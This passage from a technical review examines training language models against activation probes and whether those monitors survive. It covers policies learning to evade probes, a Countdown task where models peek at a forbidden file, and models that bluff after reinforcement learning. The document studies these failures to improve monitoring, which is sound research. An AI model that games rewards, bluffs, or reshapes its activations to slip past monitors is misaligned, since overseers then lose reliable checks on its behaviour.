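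These comparisons all assume that the hallucination study ran long enough to show a failure if one was coming. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for Countdown and its KL weight was 20 times as large, although these settings don't compare exactly across different set-ups. At step 20, run A would also have looked like a success, because the probe's score was up by 0.11 and accuracy was no worse. The share of claims that Gemma's policy fixed was still rising when training stopped at step 360, and Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that further optimization would teach the policy to evade the probe.

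## When the gradient passes through the probe

When training treats a probe's score as a plain number, as in the two studies just described, it can improve the score only by changing what the policy writes. Differentiating the score adds the activation term from the earlier derivation, so training can also raise a text's score by changing the policy's activations on that same text. In the experiments so far, this makes the original probe much less reliable, but a refitted probe usually works.

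### Two axes

Suppose a model's activation is two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and a hallucination probe uses only the first, with p = σ(2h₁). Training penalizes the average p. The table shows two ways to reduce the penalty to nearly zero while the model still distinguishes supported statements from invented ones.

| | Supported statements | Invented statements | Probe scores | AUROC, fixed probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
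|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.12 and 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Both groups shift | (−4, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.0003 and 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| The distinction moves to h₂ | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | 0.002 and 0.002 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the shift, a cutoff of 0.5 flags nothing, but the scores keep their order, so a new offset would repair the probe. No offset helps after the move to h₂. The model's text can stay the same in every row if its later layers compensate for the shift or read h₂ instead of h₁.

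The penalty itself gives the model no reason to keep the distinction. That reason comes from the rest of the training objective, for example if the distinction helps the model decide when to hedge. Fel and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the probe's direction is deleted outright, the limit of a very strong penalty. In two dimensions, let c be the feature (1 for invented, −1 for supported), and let the model write it on the second axis as h₂ = b·c. Later layers multiply h₂ by u, and the task needs the result to be βc. The squared error is then ½(ub − β)², and gradient descent on b gives

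db/dt = u(β − ub)

At the start b is zero, so the new encoding grows at the rate uβ. It starts growing immediately if u isn't zero, that is, if later layers already read the second axis for some other purpose. A real network with thousands of dimensions has many such axes.

### The prohibited file

Fel and colleagues compared training with and without this gradient on a version of Countdown that rewards cheating. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, reads its numbers from one file and submits equations. The prompt gives only a range for the target and forbids opening a second file, which contains the target itself. The policy can also find the target honestly, because it is always the lowest number in the range, but it has to discover this. A policy that succeeds on its nth submission gets a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and one that never succeeds gets nothing, so the policy can get a high reward by opening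 the forbidden file.

They fitted a linear probe to the untrained model's activations at the marker that opens a tool call, to separate calls to the prohibited file from permitted ones. (They also tried a direction computed from synthetic examples of cheating on software tasks.) An attempt's raw score M is the highest value along the probe's direction at any token. The reward then becomes

r′ = r − λ_g · (M − M̄)/σ_M

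where M̄ and σ_M are the mean and standard deviation of M over a group of 32 attempts. The weight λ_g is at most 0.4 and shrinks as the rewards within the group become more alike. It is zero if they are all equal, so a policy that always peeked and always succeeded at once would face no penalty. The penalty has to work before cheating becomes universal.

The researchers computed the score in three ways. In two of them, they read the policy's own activations, either with or without passing a gradient through the score. In the third, a frozen reader processed the policy's text. The frozen reader was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction, so the third method differs from the other two in more than the gradient.

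With the task reward alone, peeking rose from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalizing a random direction made no difference. All three ways of using the real score suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the policies solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to a task the policies had not trained on, chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The untrained model peeked in 30% of these puzzles, and the penalized policies peeked in at most 0.4%.

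The original probe lost much more accuracy when training used its gradient than with the other two methods. Fel and colleagues ran held-out attempts by the untrained model through each trained policy, so the texts were the same and only the activations could differ. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of prohibited calls the probe flags and the share of permitted calls it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. With the gradient, the original probe fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. With the other two methods, it still scored 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. Using the gradient brought no clear gain in behaviour.

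Balanced accuracy depends on a cutoff, so 0.57 could reflect only a shift, as in the second row of the table above, but the probe's direction also rotated. The cosine between the refitted direction and the original was 0.53 (about 58°) with the gradient and 0.65 to 0.75 (about 49° to 41°) with the other methods. Even the other methods moved the direction a long way, and some of that movement would probably happen with no probe in the loss.

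This probe detects an action, opening a file, rather than whether the model knows an answer. The mechanism carries over to self-knowledge, because the activation term pushes h along the probe's direction whatever the probe was fitted to detect. The good behavioural result is less likely to carry over. Here the policy could stop opening the file and use an honest strategy that earned just as much reward, but a policy can't decide to know a fact. It can abstain or leave a claim out, but if the reward also favours complete answers, changing the activations may be the easiest way left to improve the score. For P(IK), changing the activations is the only way, because P(IK) depends only on the question.

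### Updating the probe during training

One response is to keep refitting the probe while the model trains. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested this on harmfulness and dishonesty. Their training signal came entirely from probes, apart from a KL penalty that preserved ordinary abilities. At each step the model wrote answers, and a probe gave each token a score z = w·h + b, positive for harmful text. Training then differentiated the loss

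max(0, 1 + z)

with respect to the model's weights. The loss is zero once z is −1 or lower.

With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, its direction rotated by up to about 90° and the models' behaviour improved. Fel and colleagues reran both versions on two models whose answers to harmful requests initially scored about 0.70 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. After 50 model updates, the score had fallen to between 0.53 and 0.62 with a fixed probe, and to between 0.05 and 0.07 with an updated probe.

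The likely reason is that the updates always used the same labelled harmful and harmless answers, as encoded by the current model. If training shifts every activation, the labelled examples shift too and the boundary follows them. The model can then lower the loss only by making its new answers look more like the harmless examples relative to the harmful ones. Writing something harmless is one way to do that, but not the only way. Many of the answers from Libon and colleagues' selected models were broken text, especially those from Mistral-7B, and at most 1% were explicit refusals.

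The dishonesty experiment is closer to self-knowledge. Libon and colleagues fitted probes to examples of instructed lying and trained Qwen3-14B against them. They then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer, and the answers stayed coherent. But a model can lie only if it has a belief to contradict, and most hallucinations occur because the model has no answer. Training can make a model say what it believes without teaching it anything, so this result doesn't show that the method would reduce invented facts.

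### The old probe and the new one

Libon and colleagues conclude that the model can still be monitored after their training. Their evidence is that linear probes fitted from scratch after training reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Fel and colleagues also tested the original harmfulness probe, which did much worse.

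| Harmfulness training, 50 updates | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.87 | |
| Gradient through a fixed or updated probe | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Same probe as a reward, no gradient | 0.84 to 0.86 | |

These are AUROC values, so a shift of the whole distribution can't explain the drop. Harmful and harmless answers must have become harder to tell apart along the old direction. The loss may contribute because it pushes only on tokens that score above −1. Harmful tokens start higher and get pushed further, which narrows the gap. After 400 updates on Mistral-7B, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. Refitted probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

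In another experiment, Fel and colleagues isolated the gradient's effect by adding the gradient through the original probe to a loss that otherwise acted on the policy only through its token probabilities. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one training run, but the result agrees with the Countdown result, which averaged three runs.

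The monitor therefore keeps working only if its operator can refit it, which requires labelled examples that are still valid. That is a problem for P(IK) but not for harmful or invented text in a fixed answer. The main harmfulness tests of the refitted probes were also easy in one respect, because both studies used answers from an existing dataset rather than ones the trained models wrote. These results show that the models still encode the difference between harmful and harmless text, but they don't measure how well a new probe would catch the failures that remain in the models' own writing.

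Refitting very often could also lead a network to encode the information in a form linear probes can't read. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small artificial network by deleting the unwanted feature's current direction every K steps. When K was 20 or more, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between deletions, and a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of the feature's variance. When K was 10 or less, a linear probe explained under 2%, but a nonlinear one explained 99%, and the network still used the feature. The experiment used only one seed, and deleting the direction entirely is harsher than a penalty. The language models trained against harmfulness probes showed little sign of this effect. A nonlinear probe added only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC over a linear one, about as much as in a model trained without the harmfulness penalty.

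Removing the gradient doesn't prevent the text from degrading. In long runs with a frozen reader, the original probe kept an AUROC of about 0.85 and measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the models' answers to harmful requests became long moralizing passages or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of a set of safe questions.

### Toxicity, ensembles and refitting

Training against a probe predates these studies. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, by penalizing a linear probe's score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, then asked how much such training damages the probe and whether several probes would help. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, and fitted each probe to 500 of its replies to toxic comments. A separate text classifier supplied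 the labels.

Their supervised method trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments, with the loss

L = L_LM + λ·p(h)

where L_LM is the usual next-token loss, p(h) is the probe's estimate of toxicity, and λ was 1. The gradient passed through the probe, which stayed fixed. Since the comments were fixed too, the penalty could only change how the model encoded them.

The preference-based method used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe picked the least and most toxic as the pair. The probe only chose the pairs, so no gradient passed through it. In a comparison run, the text classifier chose the pairs instead. The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUROC of the probes used in training, probes fitted before training but held out,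 and new probes fitted afterwards.

| Method | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
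| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The supervised penalty lowered the training probe's AUROC by only 0.032, a smaller drop than those in the harmfulness study. But this was a weak test, because the penalty reduced toxic replies by only three percentage points on 100 prompts, which is little evidence that it changed the model's behaviour at all. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training mostly lowered the scores and kept their order.

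In the supervised runs, training against an ensemble of probes, one at a time in rotation, halved the loss of AUROC on the training probes, but toxicity was no lower and held-out probes did no better than with a single probe. The ensemble had looked promising because the ten probes pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.25, so a change that evades one might not evade the rest. Fitting a new probe after training worked about as well as the ensemble, and Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary where refitting is possible.

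Their more surprising claim is that DPO with probe-chosen pairs preserves detection better than DPO with classifier-chosen pairs. They suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features the probe used to tell the replies apart. This is hard to accept as it stands, because once the pairs are chosen, the DPO loss depends only on text in both cases. The choice of pairs could still explain the difference, but so could noise. Each result comes from one seed, and with the text classifier, new probes did worse (0.770) than old ones (0.866), although a new probe should normally suit the changed activations better.

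### Changing the model to help the probe

Passing a gradient through a probe can also make it more accurate, if the loss compares the score with a correct label. A penalty on the score p pushes the activation against the probe's direction w whatever the label is. Let t be 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 for a supported one. The cross-entropy loss used to fit probes moves the activation in proportion to

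(t − p)·w

instead. This pushes hallucinated tokens up the probe's direction and supported ones down it, so the two groups separate.

Obeso and colleagues did this with the adapters mentioned earlier, which they trained together with the probe's weights. The total loss was (1 − λ) times the probe's loss plus λ times the KL penalty. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, with the KL divergence averaged over tokens.

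| Configuration | AUROC on long answers | KL divergence from the original model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0.854 | 0 | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no KL penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 63.4% |
| Adapters, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 67.6% |
| Adapters, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 71.2% |

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 kept about 90% of the gain in AUROC and cut the divergence by a factor of more than 20. A weight of 0.01 was too weak. At that weight, a judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 32.5% of the time, no better than with no penalty. A KL penalty still lets the activations change, which can let a model evade a probe when training penalizes the probe's score. Here the model was trained on the labels, so the changes in its activations improved detection.

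With light regularization, some adapted models also wrote more cautiously, although the loss did not reward caution. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong name for a referee, as the original model had, but added that it could not confirm the name. Llama-3.1-8B cited studies on collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. These are selected examples, and Obeso and colleagues saw the change only when the probe read the last layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that layer's activations, so separating known from invented facts there may easily affect word choice. Nobody has measured whether the caution appears mainly where the model would otherwise be wrong.

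## How ordinary training makes a fixed probe outdated

A fixed probe can stop working even if nobody trains the model against it. Almost any training changes how a model encodes some things, an effect known as representation drift. To judge the damage described in the previous section, we need to know how much accuracy the probe would have lost if the model had trained on something else.

Other problems are easy to mistake for drift. Training may teach a model new answers, so that old labels of which questions it can answer become wrong. It may also change the model's outputs without changing what it encodes, so the model stops answering "I don't know" even when a probe can still detect that it lacks the answer. Sometimes the probe never measured what its name suggests, and this becomes apparent only when the model's behavior changes.

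### Fixed probes after routine updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured this baseline for four linear safety probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted them on the original models, updated the models in twelve ways that did not use the probes' scores, and applied the old probes to the new activations. Some updates quantized the models, storing their weights with fewer bits. The others trained adapters on ordinary instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. Each case in the table is one combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

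| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Cases that lost 0.05 or more | Cases that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Adapters | 1,440 | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapters on a quantized model | 240 | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Adapters usually caused only a small loss, but they made some probes useless. The loss depended heavily on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes for requests that should be refused, even though some of the adapters were trained on refusals. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also finds a clear loss after fine-tuning on refusals and no comparable loss after quantization alone.

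In the harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues, the original probe lost 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC when its score was a plain reward, no more than a probe loses after an ordinary update. When the gradient passed through the probe, it lost 0.23 to 0.29, far more than the typical loss in the figures above. This comparison is rough because the models and the amount of training differ.

New probes fitted on Duan's updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly survived. Duan also repaired the old probes without any new labels, by realigning the new activations with the old ones. One way to do this is to run the same texts through both models and find the matrix A and the vector c that minimize

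Σ ‖A·h_new(x) + c − h_old(x)‖²

over the texts x. The old probe then reads A·h_new + c. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it in Duan's test.

Drift can be much faster during a model's main training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted at this stage fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A map of the kind described above restored them in all nine cases, but a pure rotation corrected only about half of the drift. The term "rotated direction" is therefore approximate, because the change also stretches and skews the activations.

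None of these probes estimates self-knowledge. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closer, with probes that predict a model's benchmark performance. One design, fitted at training step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while the AUROC of an adapter-based design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. In the hallucination study, the reward probes chose repairs about equally well from the trained policy's activations and from the frozen reader's, so drift isn't inevitable after reinforcement learning either.

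### How far a direction can turn

A probe can tolerate a surprisingly large rotation of the direction that separates the classes. Suppose the probe's scores for both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If training rotates that direction by an angle θ without changing the spread of the scores, the separation between the old probe's mean scores falls to d·cos θ. With d = 3, the AUROC is 0.98 before training, 0.97 after a rotation of 30° and 0.86 after a rotation of 60°. For a weaker probe with d = 1, the same rotations reduce the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.73 and 0.64.

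Tsatsos (2026) found similarly small losses in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and one fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. Rotation alone is therefore poor evidence that a probe has failed.

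*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports the largest rotation. It compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a public version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The direction that separated reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of about 0.45 between the two models, an angle of about 63°. New probes on the trained model still had an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi concludes that the information survived but its geometry changed.

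Training may not account for all of that angle. Even within the untrained model, Nabi's two ways of computing the direction (a difference of averages and a fitted probe) had an average cosine of only 0.85. The two classes are so easy to separate that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.99, and many directions can separate such classes equally well. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Nabi didn't train the public version and can't rule out other differences. An AUROC of 1.00 for a new probe doesn't show how well the old one would do.

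Reinforcement learning doesn't always move activations this much. Tsatsos left models trained by reinforcement learning alone out of his main study because they had hardly changed from their base models. The cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.49 at the last layer in Nabi's model. Results vary so widely that published figures can't replace a measurement on the training run in question.

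### Models that stop reporting what they encode

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, applied an old probe to models after reinforcement learning. Each logic problem gave some facts, some rules for deriving more facts, and a goal. A model with 3 billion parameters had to answer either that the goal was derivable and give a proof, or that it was underivable and list every derivable fact. A program checked the proof or the list.

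The reward was designed to make bluffing attractive. A valid proof earned 1, "derivable" without a valid proof earned 0.6, and "underivable" earned r if the list was right and 0 if it was wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model's lists were right 77% of the time, so an honest attempt at an underivable problem earned 0.77r on average. With r = 0.62, that is 0.48, less than the certain 0.6 for a bluff. In runs with this value of r, the model stopped answering "underivable" altogether within 60 steps.

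Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to tell derivable from underivable problems. It was 99% accurate, and they never used it in a reward. The table shows how it did on the trained models.

| Outcome of the run | Fixed probe, accuracy at the old cutoff | Fixed probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed into bluffing (10 runs) | 51–73% | 0.92–0.99 | 98–99% |
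| Ended honest | 91–99.6% | 0.99–1.00 | 98–99.6% |

In the collapsed models, the average score of underivable problems had risen above the cutoff of zero, to between +2 and +13. Derivable problems still scored higher, at +22 to +27. The probe still mostly ranked the problems in the right order, so a new cutoff would correct most of the errors. With the old cutoff, the probe would have classified most of the problems the model bluffed on as derivable.

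All these runs started from the same model and lasted 100 to 160 steps, so the amount of training doesn't explain why the old cutoff failed in only some of them. The failures coincided with changes in the model's behaviour. The scores moved past the cutoff much as they did when Libon and colleagues trained against a fixed probe, so this kind of shift doesn't prove that a model learned to evade the probe.

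Bottman and Oblomkov conclude from their result that the collapsed models still represent the truth and are bluffing. They have good evidence that the truth is still encoded. They made each underivable problem by changing one element in one rule of a derivable problem, so a probe can't get the answer from length or the number of rules. But this doesn't show that the models still use that information, because a probe can read something that has no effect on the output.

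Supervised fine-tuning can produce a similar split. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA questions. The model then often invented answers when it should have said "I don't know". Probes fitted on the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the lost honesty in only 60 updates, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn the distinction from scratch.

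They also reset selected neurons to the values they had before fine-tuning. Averaged over five benchmarks, the F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 52 to 66. Resetting the same number of random neurons raised it only to 54. This supports their view that fine-tuning had damaged particular parts of the network that the model uses to express ignorance.

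Their broader claim, that self-knowledge remains intact, needs more evidence. They measured the probes by AUROC, which would miss a shift like the one in the bluffing models. They also tested the probes on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. These questions are unanswerable whatever a model learns, so a probe could do well by detecting odd premises without measuring what this model knows.

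The position where a probe is read may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted probes for a text's authorship on base models and tested them on the post-trained versions. The probes worked at the tokens of the text but less well where the answer forms. P(IK) is read where the answer forms, so post-training may be more likely to make it outdated than probes read on the text itself.

### Labels that go out of date

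Testing a P(IK) probe with labels made before training can favour an outdated probe. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions and training teaches it 20 more. A probe that followed this change perfectly would give high scores to 60 questions. Its AUROC on the old labels would be only 0.83, because the 20 newly learned questions, which those labels mark as unknown, would score as high as the known ones. A probe that still detected the model's old knowledge would get a perfect 1 on the old labels and 0.83 on correct new ones.

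Changes of this size can happen quickly. In four of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs with a reward just below break-even, the share of correct lists rose from 77% to 86–87% within 160 steps. Control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward, and the share stayed near 77% for as long as the model kept making many attempts. In the runs with real checking, a P(IK) score of 0.77 would have become about ten points too low even if the activations for each prompt had not moved.

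Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) may have had the same problem in *TruthRL* when they used such labels in a reward. Their basic reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a variant, they first sampled 256 answers to every training question and marked a question as outside the model's knowledge if none was right. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any answer, even a correct one, earned −1, so the model was penalized if it later learned the answer and gave it.

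The labels came from sampled answers, with no probe on activations, but a P(IK) probe learns from labels of this kind. If 256 samples contain no correct answer, the success rate is probably below about 1.2%, and a small improvement is enough to make the label wrong.

Adding the labels made the results worse. On CRAG, a factual benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents got a truthfulness score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 37.2 with the basic reward and 32.7 with the labels added. The average over four benchmarks fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

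That is plausible, but the variant also gave a larger reward for abstaining, which could do harm by itself. When they rewarded every abstention with +0.5, regardless of the labels, the CRAG score fell to 34.7. But that bonus reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, whereas the labelled variant increased them to 21.9%, so the larger reward can't be the whole explanation. Redrawing the 256 samples periodically during training would test the effect of stale labels directly.

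Realigning the new model's activations to resemble the old model's can restore a probe's access to what the model encodes. It doesn't solve this problem, though, because it provides no new information about which questions the model can now answer.

### Labels that were ambiguous from the start

A probe can also fail after training because its original labels matched two different quantities. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial.

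When the user is an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe fitted only on these honest trials gets identical labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or an expected-answer probe, so the data can't settle which it is. When the user is a rival, the two labels are opposites. For any probe, this means that

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(expected answer) = 1

on the rival trials. A truth probe that scores near zero there is an excellent expected-answer probe. Jayabahu compared probes fitted on honest trials with probes fitted on both kinds of trial, using Gemma-2-9B.

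| How the model came to deceive | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, fitted on honest trials | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the model to hide the truth. But the instructed model had no such training, and the probe failed on it in almost the same way. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also found the truth in the trained model. (It had about twice as many examples and needed labelled cases of deception, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The bit was also in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it.)

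Refitting doesn't automatically remove the ambiguity, because a difference between two refitted probes may come from the fitting alone. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on the honest trials for each. The new probes' AUROCs for truth on the rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, although the model's weights never changed. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one version, both the refitted and the fixed probe classified the honest trials perfectly, but on the rival trials the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the fixed probe's was 0.986.

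The probe in the bluffing study has a milder form of this ambiguity. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered about 99% of underivable problems honestly, so "the goal is derivable" and "the model is about to answer 'derivable'" were nearly the same label. If the probe partly detected the upcoming answer, its scores would be expected to shift towards "derivable", as they later did. Even then, the scores could keep their order if the model remained slightly less inclined to answer "derivable" for underivable problems.

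Self-knowledge probes can have the same flaw. If a model answers what it knows and declines the rest, "knows the answer" and "will attempt an answer" are nearly identical labels. After training that discourages abstaining, the labels no longer match, and a probe that had learned to predict attempts will seem to have stopped detecting what the model knows. To prevent this, the fitting data should include questions that the model attempted and got wrong, and questions that it declined but could have answered.

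### A control-run procedure

To find out whether optimizing against a probe damaged it, a researcher has to rule out these other causes. The following procedure would rule out most of them.

1. Before training, test the probe on the original model in cases where the intended label and its likely rival disagree, for example by instructing the model to guess when it would normally decline. If the probe already fails there, the labels are at fault.
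2. Train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, with the same data and settings, and put the probe's score in the reward of only one. A useful third copy gets the same scores in shuffled order, which keeps the size of the reward and removes its information.
3. Sample new answers from each trained model and grade them, so that the labels describe what that model can do now. With 30 samples per question, as in the original P(IK) study, the standard error of a success rate is at most 0.09.
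4. Using the fresh labels, compare the fixed probe with a refitted one on each model, on the same held-out questions.

Suppose the fixed probe's AUROC is 0.90 before training, 0.84 in the control copy and 0.72 in the copy trained with the probe in its reward. Ordinary training then accounts for 0.06 of the drop, and including the probe in the reward accounts for the other 0.12. The remaining measurements show what kind of change took place.

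| Cause | Fixed probe, fresh labels | Refitted probe, fresh labels | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated direction | Ranks poorly | Ranks well | Realigning the activations restores the fixed probe |
| Shifted scores | Ranks well, but the old cutoff fails | Ranks well | A new offset restores calibration |
| Changed knowledge | May still rank well | Ranks well | The results depend on whether the labels are old or new |
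| Changed expression | Ranks well | Ranks well | The model answers questions that the probe marks as unknown |
| Ambiguous labels | Fails where the two labels disagree | Works there only if fitted on such cases | The original model shows the same failure |

Several causes can act at once, and any of them can also affect the control copy, so only a difference between the copies is evidence about optimization. Even that difference can mislead if one copy's behaviour changed much more than the other's. In the bluffing study, the fixed probe's accuracy after 100 training steps ranged from 51% to over 99%, depending on what the model had learned to do. It is therefore safer to compare checkpoints with similar behaviour, or with similar KL divergence from the original model, than checkpoints with the same number of training steps.

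Each copy also needs several random seeds. Two of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs had the same payoff and differed only in the seed, but one ended 76% honest and the other 35%. The fixed probe's accuracy was 92% in one and 87% in the other. A researcher with only one run of each kind could easily have mistaken that gap for an effect of the reward.

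## Rewarding confidence, and rewarding accurate confidence

Researchers can reward confidence without a probe, and they have done so using both a model's output probabilities, which show how sure it is of what it writes, and the confidence it states as a number. Rewarding confidence alone makes a model surer of what it already favoured, whether or not it was right. A reward for accurate confidence ties the stated number to whether the answer is correct, but some versions let a model earn more reward by making a deliberate mistake.

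### Confidence from output probabilities

At each step t of an answer, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability π_t(v). The entropy at that step is

H_t = −Σ_v π_t(v) log π_t(v)

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. An entropy reward is the average of −H_t over the answer. Self-certainty measures the same thing from the other end, as the average distance from a uniform distribution U over the V tokens:

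KL(U‖π_t) = −log V − (1/V) Σ_v log π_t(v)

If a vocabulary has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the self-certainty is 0.51. At 0.99 and 0.01, entropy falls to 0.06 and self-certainty rises to 1.61. A reward equal to negative entropy can't rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

A simpler reward is log π(y), the log-probability of the whole text, often divided by its length. Majority voting works on answers instead of tokens. The model answers each question several times, and every attempt that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. None of these rewards needs a reference answer, which is their main attraction.

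These scores depend directly on the policy's weights, as a probe's score does when it comes from the policy's own activations, so the gradient has the same two terms as before. For the reward log π(y), the term that changes the score of a text already written is E[∇log π(y)], which is always zero. Detaching the score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged and gives no protection for this reward.

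### Squaring the probabilities

Suppose the reward is log π(y) and the KL penalty, with weight β, measures distance from the current policy. Substituting both into the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each optimal update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the favoured answer's probability rises to 0.36/0.52 = 0.69.

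Now suppose the model answers many questions like this, and the favoured answer is right on 60% of them and the other answer is right on the rest. The model starts out perfectly calibrated.

| Optimal updates | Probability of the favoured answer | Accuracy where the favoured answer is wrong | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
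| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Overall accuracy rises although the model has learned nothing, because it gives its favoured answer more often. Accuracy can't rise past 60%. The favoured answer is still right only 60% of the time, but its probability has reached 0.96, so the output probabilities are no longer calibrated.

Rewarding log π(y) is riskier than this example suggests, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose six different solutions, each with probability 0.1, reach the right answer, and a single wrong solution has probability 0.4. Squaring leaves the right solutions with a total of 0.06 and the wrong one with 0.16, so the share of right answers falls from 0.60 to 0.27 in one update. Majority voting would have rewarded the right answer, since it was more common, and with β = 1 would have raised its share to 0.80.

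Sharpening doesn't stop here because both the reward and the reference model change with the policy. If the reference stays at the original policy π₀, a penalty with β above 1 stops sharpening at π₀^(β/(β − 1)). With β = 2, the probability of the favoured answer rises to 0.69 and stays there. With β at 1 or below, all the probability still ends up on the most likely text. Scoring the text with a frozen reader and keeping the reference fixed also stops sharpening, at π₀^(1 + 1/β). But a weak penalty still allows a lot of sharpening. With β = 0.1, the probability of the favoured answer rises to 0.99.

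### Early gains and collapse

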